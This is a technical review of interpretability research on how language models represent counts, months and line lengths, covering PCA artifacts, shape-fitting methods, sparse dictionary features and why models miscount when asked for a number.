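In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last token, and MLPs, mostly in layers 14 to 18, then combine them. When a head compares count and width, the dot product of query and key performs the multiplication. The result is only an attention score, which can be used to detect that two values match but does not produce a new number.

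### Months turn into numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours. Months form a circle in the activations of many language models, so a model could instead get from August to February by moving halfway round the circle.

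The model does the addition in the MLP of layer 18, mostly using 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP's total. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units. None has the period of 12 that a circle of months would have.

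Feucht and colleagues also moved activations between tasks. Copying the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, and copying in the opposite direction tended to make it answer 14. They could also change the answer by rotating the circles for the sum, but only after enlarging them to ten times their natural size. Goodfire therefore describes the account as compelling but incomplete.

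The circle of months appears at the token for the input month, and it reappears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A model can therefore have a curve that fits a task well and still do the main calculation elsewhere. In Haiku, by contrast, the boundary heads act on the count curve.

Llama often goes wrong when converting the sum back to a month. Feucht and colleagues took questions that it answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied its activations into an addition prompt. In 63% of these cases, the model then gave the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question.

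## What can go wrong when measuring the shape of a representation

Llama's circle of months shows that a striking curve can matter less to a calculation than its shape suggests. Plots can also misrepresent the shape itself. Most plots of the character count average the activations at each count and show the averages on their first few principal components. Both steps can make the activations look smoother and more like a helix than they are.

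### Waves from data that never rotate

Imagine a model that records the count with a row of switches and turns on one more switch at each character. With five switches, PCA places the six possible codes as follows:

| Count | Code | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10000 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 11000 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 11100 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
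| 4 | 11110 | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 11111 | −1.08 | 0.50 |

The first component falls steadily, while the second falls and then rises again, so a plot of one against the other looks like a horseshoe. But each step in the code changes a new coordinate, at right angles to all the earlier steps, so nothing in the code rotates or repeats.

The numbers in the table are pieces of cosine waves. With n counts, component k at the j-th count is proportional to

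cos(πk(j − ½)/n)

so the first component is half a wave, the second a whole wave and the third one and a half waves. With many counts, they capture about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. In a three-dimensional plot, one coordinate changes steadily while two go up and down, which at a glance can pass for a helix.

Statisticians have known about such curves for decades. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 669 roll calls. It used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from the distances between items. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

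Their explanation needs only two conditions. The members have an order, such as from left to right, and the distances are informative mainly for members who are close together. If positions x are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and similarity falls exponentially with distance, the first two components are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

or a little over half a wave and about one whole wave. Nobody would conclude from this that political opinions rotate. The order along the curve was still real, and for the most part it agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member's votes were.

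Karkada and colleagues derived the waves for months and years in a similar way, from associations that depend on distance. The waves are therefore a real property of the similarities between the vectors, but they don't show that a model computes with angles.

Neuroscientists face the same problem with recordings from many neurons. Shinn (2023) named it "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording warn in their commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical properties of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

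### The period of 155 characters

T-Tech measured how fast the count curve turns in open models. For each count, it calculated the angle of the average activation in the plane of the first two components, then fitted a straight line to the angles. The fitted period was 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B, 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 in GPT-2. The lines in the data were at most 150 characters long. T-Tech points out the match between the period and the maximum line length but did not repeat the measurement with a different line length.

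The row of switches would score well on the same measurement. With 150 counts, its angle always turns in the same direction, and a straight line fits the angles with an R² of about 0.98, as it does in Llama. The fitted period is about 184 characters, and it would be about 170 if the half wave and the whole wave were equally large. An ordered set of averages can therefore produce a period slightly longer than the line of text without any repeating wave. GPT-2's period falls in this range. The other three models have shorter periods, so their curves turn somewhat more than the switches' curve does.

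Even so, they may not complete a full turn, which would make it hard to tell a circle from a horseshoe. In Llama, the angle changes by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, or about 290 degrees over the whole line. The fitted period is shorter than this average implies, probably because the angle changes faster in the middle of the line than at the ends, as it does with the switches.

Longer lines would distinguish a wave from a horseshoe. On lines of 300 characters, a wave with a period of 155 would go round almost twice, whereas a horseshoe would stretch to the new length and still make less than one turn. If the curve made no second turn, the period would probably reflect the range of the data. However, the curve could also continue turning in other dimensions, or the model could count badly on long lines.

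### Evidence that does not depend on PCA

Cosine similarities between full activation vectors can help check whether PCA created a bend, since calculating them doesn't require PCA. For the switches, after subtracting the average of the six codes, the similarities between count 0 and counts 1 to 5 are 0.61, 0.03, −0.53, −0.70 and −0.64. They rise slightly at the end but stay well below zero. In Haiku, the similarity between distant counts becomes positive again, so the curve bends back on itself in a way that the switches don't, and PCA did not create that bend. But crowding points into a few dimensions can also produce this return to positive similarity, called ringing, so ringing doesn't establish a particular period or show that the model uses the bend.

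The alignment inside attention heads is better evidence that the model uses the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the alignment from the heads' own weights, so a plotting artifact could not explain why a boundary head in Haiku aligns the count and width curves while a random head does not. The result supports a multidimensional curve that the head can slide along itself, but it doesn't single out a helix, because other curves made of waves would allow the same slide. The evidence covers only Haiku and, in a related task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not the smaller open models for which T-Tech fitted a period.

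Causal tests show that line breaking depends on the subspace that contains the count, but they provide weaker evidence about the shape of the curve within that subspace.

### What averages hide

An average can be precise even when individual tokens vary a lot. Suppose the averages for neighbouring counts are 1 unit apart along some direction, and tokens with the same count typically differ from their average by 10 units. With 1,000 tokens per count, the error in each average is about 10/√1,000, or 0.3 units. The averages will form a clean line, even though many tokens with a count of 42 lie farther along that direction than tokens with a count of 52.

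In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that three components capture 96.8% of the variance of the averages, but an ideal helix accounts for only 69% of the variance of individual tokens, even within the three directions that the helix probes read. The remaining 31% includes both the scatter of tokens around their averages and the averages' own departures from the ideal helix. A PCA of averages leaves out the scatter, so its percentages cannot show how well a later layer could read the count from a single token.

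Averaging can also create a smooth curve where no individual text has one. If a feature switches abruptly from 0 to 1 at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 characters in five different documents, its average activity climbs in steps of 0.2. With many documents, the average would become a smooth slope, even though the feature is either fully on or fully off at any single token. Plots that show features rising and falling gently with the count are averages of this kind, so they need to be compared with single documents.

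The averages for different counts also come from different mixtures of text. In the rewrapped prose that Gurnee and colleagues used, a token can have a count of 120 only if the line width is at least 120. If every text appears at all 28 widths, the lines that reach 10 characters have an average width of about 56, and those that reach 120 have an average width of about 134. The averages for high counts therefore also reflect whatever distinguishes text with long lines.

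Haiku represents line width mainly on newline tokens, which should limit the effect, but at least one of its count features responds more strongly in text with long lines. To check, researchers could plot a separate curve for each line width and see whether the curves coincide.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Measuring how much better a helix fits than a plain arc takes more than a plot. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) developed a formal comparison in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* and applied it to two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They studied 108 quantities, such as the digits of each number and the carry, always at the equals sign before the answer.

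For a quantity with value v, their model of the activation within the probe's subspace is

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise

where φ(v) gives the coordinates of v on an ideal shape, and the matrix W can rotate, stretch or flatten that shape. For a circle with period T, for example, φ(v) consists of cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T). Each shape's score, called its evidence, is the probability of the observed activations, averaged over all the matrices W that the method allows. A shape with more coordinates can fit more patterns, but it also spreads its probability over more of them. It scores higher only if the extra coordinates improve the fit enough.

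Kumar and colleagues also included a baseline with no periodic part, a cubic polynomial in v. They selected a shape only if it beat this baseline by at least 5 nats, which means that the data are about 150 times as probable under the shape. Each case below is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preprocessing the activations:

| Shape | What it consists of | Cases with the highest evidence |
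|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | A helix whose radius changes with the value | 1,208 |
| Torus | Two circles with different periods | 230 |
| Cubic baseline | A smooth curve without repetition | 13 |
| Circle | One repeating wave | 4 |
| Helix | A circle plus a steady rise | 2 |

The plain helix almost never ranked first, although Kantamneni and Tegmark had described numbers as a helix in the same three models. Kumar and colleagues consider their result a refinement of that description, because a ribbon includes the helix as a special case. The size of the margins supports this reading. Among the best-supported comparisons for the main arithmetic quantities, the winning shape beat the baseline by a median of 10,866 nats. Evidence adds up over thousands of problems, so a small but consistent departure from a helix can make another shape rank higher even when the helix is a good approximation.

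A plot also cannot show whether a shape belongs to the quantity at all. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the digit 1 might come from the model's representation of 21. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape owned if its advantage over the baseline grew, and inherited otherwise. Of 1,330 cases, 81% were inherited. That figure depends on which related quantities the researchers listed beforehand, and on their strict rule, which counts a shape as inherited even if its advantage stays the same.

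The model's answer may not depend on the shape. Replacing the activation with its average along the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the whole probe subspace. The shape has at most five dimensions, while the probe subspace has a median of nine, so the shape accounts for much of the effect. But owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41% versus 42% of the time), and only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all of the paper's criteria.

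Kumar and colleagues did not test character counts, and their method would need changes to do so. If the period is as long as the line, a ribbon is just a flexible curve with five coordinates, so fitting better than a cubic with three would not show that anything rotates. The first five waves of the horseshoe would be a better baseline. The ownership test would also fail on text with a single line width. If every line has 150 characters, the character count and the number of characters remaining contain the same information, so removing one removes the other.

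Researchers can also compare shapes by how well they predict unseen cases. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters what lies near 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They fitted a linear map from the activations to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time, and used the map to predict that object's position. For six of the models, the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees, roughly the radius of a constellation.

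If the models held a flat map of the sky instead, the map would have to cut the sky somewhere, and two neighbouring stars could end up at opposite edges. The distances between activations showed no sign of such a cut.

For character counts, leaving out one value would be too easy a test, because the averages at 41 and 43 almost determine the average at 42 on any smooth curve. A useful test would leave out a long stretch of counts. If a helix fitted to counts 1 to 100 also predicted the averages from 101 to 150, that would be stronger evidence for the helix than a good fit to all 150.

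The experiment on the night sky also shows how much the results of PCA depend on the choice of text. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts, such as ones about an object's age or discoverer, the sphere almost vanished from the first eight components. The models' weights had not changed, but position in the sky was no longer one of the main ways the activations differed.

### Dictionary features compared with curves

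Dictionary features describe the count without starting from averages or principal components, but they have their own problems. One possible problem, raised by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, is that a larger dictionary may divide a curve ever more finely. This did not happen in the three dictionaries of different sizes that Gurnee and colleagues tried on Haiku. Features covered similar ranges of the count in all three, and those that split did so by line width rather than into shorter ranges. A much larger dictionary could still behave differently.

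Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve:

| Arrangement | For a count curve in six dimensions |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same few features are active at every count, with varying strength |
| Tiling | Each feature is active over its own part of the line |
| Dilution | Many redundant features are active, some over short ranges and some over long ones |

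Haiku's ten count features are a case of tiling, but in Bhalla and colleagues' tests, sparse autoencoders usually ended up in the diluted state. On artificial data with known curves, capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. Unrelated curves shared features when the limit was lower, and individual features became less specific when it was higher.

The result in Haiku may look neat partly because of how Gurnee and colleagues chose features. They kept only the ten features, out of 10 million in the dictionary, whose average activity varied smoothly with the count. This would have excluded features that vary less smoothly but still carry some information about the count. But the ten features closely reconstruct the average curve, so the excluded features add little to the averages.

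T-Tech checked the features in open models by projecting the average activations onto the space spanned by the features that vary most with the count. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projected curve nearly overlapped the original, but the gaps were larger in GPT-2. This test is easier to pass than the one Gurnee and colleagues ran in Haiku, where they rebuilt the curve from the features' actual activities. Projection only tests whether the curve lies in the space the features span.

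The features and the curve can describe the same calculation, but the description in features is more complicated. With ten features for the count and ten for the line width, a full account of a boundary head would need 100 numbers, one for each pair. The same head can be described with curves as sliding one curve along the other by a few characters. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail in the feature description a complexity tax, and they note that avoiding it took them a lot of time and required a variable they could measure.

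The curve also explains why changing a single feature often works badly. Bhalla and colleagues point out that increasing one feature moves the activation off the curve, to a point that may not correspond to any value. To change a count from 42 to 52, a researcher must lower some features and raise others, or replace the activation's whole position in the subspace, as the Haiku experiments did.

Automatic labels make features that track position harder to find. In the open models, the labels often missed a feature's link with position, probably because they are based on examples of text in which the feature is active. The words fifty characters into a line can be about anything, and a short excerpt may not include the preceding newline. T-Tech therefore ranked features by how much their average activity varied with position. This also finds features that peak in the middle of the line, which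 a search for steadily rising activity would miss. But researchers have to suspect that position matters before they can use such a ranking.

### Searching for curves without a known variable

When Gurnee and colleagues began studying Haiku, they did not suspect which quantities mattered. Their early attempts with probes and patching failed partly because they had not yet separated the count from the line width, and partly because they looked for a single direction when the representation was a curve. They then used dictionary features from the attribution graph to identify the right variables. They describe their success as proof that such structures exist, not as a general method for finding them.

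Some earlier searches grouped features whose decoders point in similar directions, which can miss much of a curve. Neighbouring count features in Haiku have similar decoders, but features further apart have negative similarity, so the method might find a few short pieces of the curve and treat them as unrelated.

Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which features are active together. They record only whether each feature is on (1) or off (0) and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally used for magnets. If sᵢ is the state of feature i, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

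exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ reflects how often a feature is on, and Jᵢⱼ describes how two features affect each other's chances. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that they tend to be on together, as in capture. A negative one means that they tend to exclude each other, as distant parts of a tiled curve do. Features with strong links of either kind form a group, and the group may trace a curve.

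On artificial data, this method recovered the correct groups and the shapes of all the curves and surfaces the researchers had put in. In a language model, it found the curves the researchers had already identified using known variables, along with new ones. They still consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing, but they recommend it as the best option until better ways of extracting features exist.

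The method should be easier to use for counts than for rare concepts. Two independent features that are each active on 20% of tokens should be active together on 4%, so a complete lack of overlap is obvious. If each is active on one token in 10,000, they should overlap only once in 100 million tokens, so finding no overlap is very weak evidence that they exclude each other. Character count features are active on most lines of wrapped text, but a curve for the number of moves in a chess game would appear far less often.

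Even a correct grouping of features doesn't show what the features represent. A researcher who grouped Haiku's ten count features correctly would know that they belong together, but not whether they track characters, tokens or the fraction of the line that is full. These three quantities rise together on ordinary text, so the researcher would need text that separates them, such as lines with unusually long words and documents with different line widths.

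## Why models miscount when asked for a number

Some models that keep track of line length fail when a prompt asks them for a count. The Gemma-2 models in T-Tech's tests predicted more than 70% of the newlines in wrapped text. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and other open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the models did little better than guessing.

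Explicit counting, or stating a count as a number, is harder than line breaking because a small error that hardly matters for a line break makes a stated count wrong. The model also has to turn the count into a digit at the end of the prompt, whereas in line breaking it only has to raise or lower the probability of a newline.

A wrong answer could come from any of three faults, and each predicts a different experimental result:

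| Possible fault | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The model never computes the count | No probe can read the count once related quantities, such as prompt length, are held fixed |
| The model computes the count but doesn't use it for the answer | A probe can read the count, but changing it there leaves the answer the same |
| A later component replaces the right answer | Removing that component brings the right answer back |

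### A model that answers 8

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how many times "apple" appears in a list, and told them to reply only with an integer. The answers were as follows:

| Model | Ten "apple"s | Ten "apple"s with commas | Nine "apple"s and a "banana" | Ten different words |
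|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every list of 8 to 15 "apple"s that Venkatesh tried. It also answered 8 for ten repetitions of "cat", "the" or "X", but it counted ten 0s or ten 1s correctly. Small changes in wording also affect Llama-3.2-3B's answers. It correctly answered 10 when asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear".

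Nevertheless, a linear probe for the count reached an R² above 0.99 at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B after the first. To find where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer. This shows which token would rank highest if the network stopped there. In layer 14 of 16, the highest-ranked number was 12 before the MLP and 8 after it. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

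But the 12 that the MLP replaced was also wrong. It was the top candidate there for every list length from 8 to 15. The correct answer, 10, was among the top five candidates but never led.

Removing the MLP's output didn't repair the answer either. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh also replaced the output of an MLP in layer 26 with its average over lists of different words, which worked better:

| "apple"s in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
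|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MLP output removed | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MLP output replaced | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

After the replacement, every answer from Llama-3.2-3B was right or off by one. The replacement was the same for all lists, so the differences between these answers must come from the rest of the network. This is reasonable evidence that a late component in this model hides a roughly correct count. The same explanation failed the test in Llama-3.2-1B, where the replacement even broke the one answer that had been right, for a list of 8.

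### Reading the count or the length

Venkatesh fitted the probe on 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. Each additional "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, and attention heads can easily pick up prompt length from the share of attention left on a start token. The probe would therefore have the same R² whether it detected the length of the prompt or the number of "apple"s.

For these prompts, a model could get the right answer by subtracting the number of tokens in the instruction from the length. But even if a probe can read the length, that does not show that the model does this subtraction or tracks which word it is counting. The prompt with a "banana" could separate the two quantities, because it is as long as the prompt with ten "apple"s but contains only nine. On that prompt, a probe for "apple"s should return 9 and a probe for length should return 10.

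All five models got this prompt wrong. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, which is consistent with relying on length, but it correctly answered 0 for a list that contained only the word "banana", so it can't be relying on length alone.

Other experiments varied count and length separately. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, generated passages of different lengths that mention different numbers of cats among other animals. A probe at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B reached an R² of 0.993. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, scattered a target item among other items and tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Dai and Fan could read the number of targets and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions.

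These results make it likely that larger models do compute a count of the requested item. They do not show whether Llama-3.2-1B does, and the contrast between a near-perfect probe and a fixed wrong answer is most striking in that model.

### Letters in a word

Errors in counting letters are harder to explain by prompt length. Datta and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, split equally among words containing the letter once, twice and three times, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Before instruction tuning, the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Most instruction-tuned versions switched between "1" and "2" and were right about 40% of the time.

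The researchers trained probes at three positions and tested them on words that the probes had not seen. In Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | Letters in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| The last token of the word | Letters in the whole word | Above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt | Letters in the whole word | Below 80% |

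The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so some of the information evidently gets lost before reaching that token. No attention head specialised in carrying it. Some of the probes' success may also come from word length, since a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on prompts that the models got wrong, and measured the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 30 percentage points in the final layer. They describe the late components that widen the gap as suppressing the correct answer.

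The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers can widen without any suppression of the correct one. If "1" rises from 0.01 to 0.50 over the last layers and the correct answer, "2", rises from 0.01 to 0.20, the gap grows from 0 to 0.30 even though "2" has become twenty times more likely. Because the researchers selected prompts that the model answered wrongly, the gap has to appear at some layer. Activation patching gives more direct evidence of suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in the last layer made the correct answer less likely when the researchers copied in its output from a prompt with that answer. The effect was 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts, so this head alone can't explain why the model does no better than chance.

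### Count directions and digit tokens

Garcia attributes the miscounting to the output layer, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, the directions that best predict the count are almost perpendicular to the vectors for number tokens. Their average absolute cosine similarity is 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions. On this account, the model has the right count but stores it in directions that have little effect on the number tokens' scores.

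To test this, Garcia retrained only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9. A second experiment left the output layer alone and trained small additions to the weights that produce queries and values in the attention heads. Garcia measured accuracy in three ways, by taking the highest-scoring digit, by taking the highest-scoring token of any kind, and by letting the model write freely:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Best digit | Best token | Free writing |
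|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit vectors | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Retrained attention | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

Retraining the digit vectors helped a lot on tests that scored only the next token, but it didn't help the model write a correct answer, whereas retraining the attention heads did. This suggests an earlier fault, in how the model moves the count to the end of the prompt, which fits the loss that Datta and colleagues measured between the word and the last token. It isn't proof, because the retraining used counting prompts and may have improved the count itself. The R² of a probe at the final layer rose from 0.974 to 0.998.

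The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they look, because a count in an early layer doesn't need to line up with the digit tokens if later layers can convert it. In Haiku, the directions for character count and line width are also close to perpendicular in the residual stream, and a boundary head rotates one onto the other when it compares them. After Garcia's attention retraining, the model usually gave the right answer even though the count direction in layer 2 was still no closer to the digit vectors than a random direction would be.

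Part of the failure also has little to do with counting. The 0.0% score for the best token means that the correct digit was never the unchanged model's most likely next token. Tokens such as spaces and newlines have longer output vectors than digits, which gives them an advantage. When Garcia tripled the length of the digit vectors, accuracy rose from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as taking the highest-scoring digit in that test.

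The baseline for free writing also depends heavily on the setup. The unchanged model scored anywhere from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the limit on answer length. Differences in counting scores across papers may therefore reflect differences in prompt format.

### Different models make different mistakes

If every model failed for the same reason, their wrong answers should look alike. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each contained. Some lists had common English words and others had random strings of letters and digits:

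| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | Slightly worse on odd lengths |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | Gives a nearby even number for an odd length |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | The same |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | The same |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Counts too few |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | Gives a nearby even number for an odd length |
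| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | Repeats a few middle-sized numbers |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all the lists of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. After the first digit of its answer for eleven words, it gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" a probability of 0.111.

The random strings take about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet every model counted them more accurately, so a higher token count doesn't by itself make counting harder. The strings may be easier to count because they are more distinct from one another.

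When a model's answer was wrong, a probe at its last layer still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. For six of the seven models, the probe data contained only lists of common words. Most such words are probably single tokens, so prompt length again rises with the number of items.

The probe also failed on lists longer than those it was trained on. After training on lists of 3 to 10 items, it never returned the correct count for lists of 11 to 15, and its predictions levelled off just below 10. This would make sense if the count lay on a curve like the one for characters in a line. A single direction can approximate a short stretch of such a curve, but it becomes inaccurate where the curve bends away.

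Ait Hou and colleagues also tried to correct the odd lengths by multiplying a late MLP's output by −0.5. This fixed about 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change fixed 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Like Venkatesh's result for Llama-3.2-1B, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppressing a single faulty component restores the correct answer.

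Some of the bias was present before instruction tuning. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points less accurate on longer odd lengths than on longer even ones, and instruction tuning widened the difference to 77 points. The researchers could not find what in the training data causes it.

### How far current models can count

The studies of "apple"s, cats, letters and short lists used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked each model how many items were in a sequence such as "a, a, a", then repeated the question with longer and longer sequences. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which its answers are mostly exact. The models could not use tools, so they could not count by running a short program.

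The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Where the table gives a range, the two numbers are for the same model with reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618–622 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 518 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 132–179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89–92 |

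Any of these models would easily count ten repetitions of the word "apple". The median capacity was 27 for models released in 2024 and 56 for those released in 2026, but newer models do not reliably count further than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 counted more than three times as far as Claude Opus 5. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, which is much too little to explain that gap.

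The capacity also depends on how the sequence is formatted. Claude Sonnet 5 could count up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The separator should not affect a general item counter. A stray "@@" can similarly disrupt Haiku's line counter.

When models count past their capacity, their mistakes often follow a pattern. In 32 of its 47 wrong answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. The model had dropped a hundred but kept the rest of the count. It made the same mistake when it wrote its answer in words, so writing digits isn't the cause. The mistake could still arise in the reasoning text the model produces before answering.

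### Moving the count inside six open models

Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-26B and gpt-oss-120b. For sequences within a model's capacity, a probe in an early layer returned the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

On longer sequences, the probes could not recover the exact count anywhere they were tested. In five of the models, the early probe's estimate still rose by 3 to 5 for every 10 additional items, so the early layers keep rough information about the total. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. A model that has lost the exact count cannot report it, however good its output layer is, so miscounts on these longer sequences are not failures to output a correct internal count.

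To find out which parts of the representation matter, the researchers changed the count in several ways:

| What they changed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| The count direction at the last token | Almost none in any model |
| The count at every item, from the middle layers on | In three of six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count |
| The whole state at the last 8 to 12 items, copied from another sequence | In three models, the answer often continued from the other sequence's count |

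The count is readable at the last token, then, but the model's answer doesn't depend on the direction that the probe reads.

The copying experiment left the text unchanged. If the copied state came from the 20th item of another sequence and five more items followed, a model that relied on that state would answer 25, whatever the real total was. The answer matched this sum exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, but in only 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b and 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B. So at least some of the time, these models keep a running count in the activations at the items and use it to answer.

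Models seem to turn a count into a digit by a general route. Dai and Fan found late directions that carry the answer, and models also use these directions to copy a number from the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with Garcia's view that counting fails because of how the output layer reads digits. In these six models, the errors start earlier, when the count loses precision and only partly reaches the last token. But Garcia's models and prompts were different, so both accounts could be right about their own cases.

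### What written-out reasoning changes

In the experiments on short lists, the models mostly had to answer immediately. If they can write first, they can put the count into the text. When Ait Hou and colleagues told three models to list the items one by one before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B got 98 to 100% right, and OLMo-2-32B, previously the worst of the seven models, got at least 97%.

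Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied this in longer texts. They hid up to 20 short records about cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked how many there were. They compared reasoning with immediate answers in 12 pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma-4, Nemotron, GLM and Ministral families. Most pairs were the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20, even in the shortest passages.

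In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, some attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once when the model has to answer immediately. When the model reasons, other heads attend mainly to the next record each time the model is about to write one down. The running count is also much clearer in the reasoning text. In Qwen3-8B, researchers could tell from the activation there which of ten items the model had reached in 98% of cases, compared with 46% at the records in the original passage.

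They then tested whether the model uses this state. In traces without numbering, they copied the activations from one item in the reasoning text to the item before it. Suppose the model has just written the fifth record and receives the state that belongs to the sixth. If it relies on that state, it should skip the sixth record and write the seventh next. Qwen skipped the next record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When each item kept its own state, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped twice. After a skip, the models nearly always continued in order.

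Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied state includes the content of the record as well as its number. The model keeps track of its place, but it may do so by looking for whatever comes after a certain city rather than for record number seven. The final answer depends on the written list. Deleting the activations for the list cut accuracy from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma, while deleting those for the records in the passage had no effect.

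Writing a list doesn't remove all errors, because each record is another chance to miss one. If the chance of a miss is γ per record and the misses are independent, the model finds all N records with a probability of

(1 − γ)ᴺ

With 20 records, the chance of missing none is 82% if γ, the chance of missing each one, is 1%, but only 36% if γ is 5%. Misses seem more common in long passages. With five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 37% to 100%, but in 20,000 tokens it raised accuracy only from 33% to 43%.

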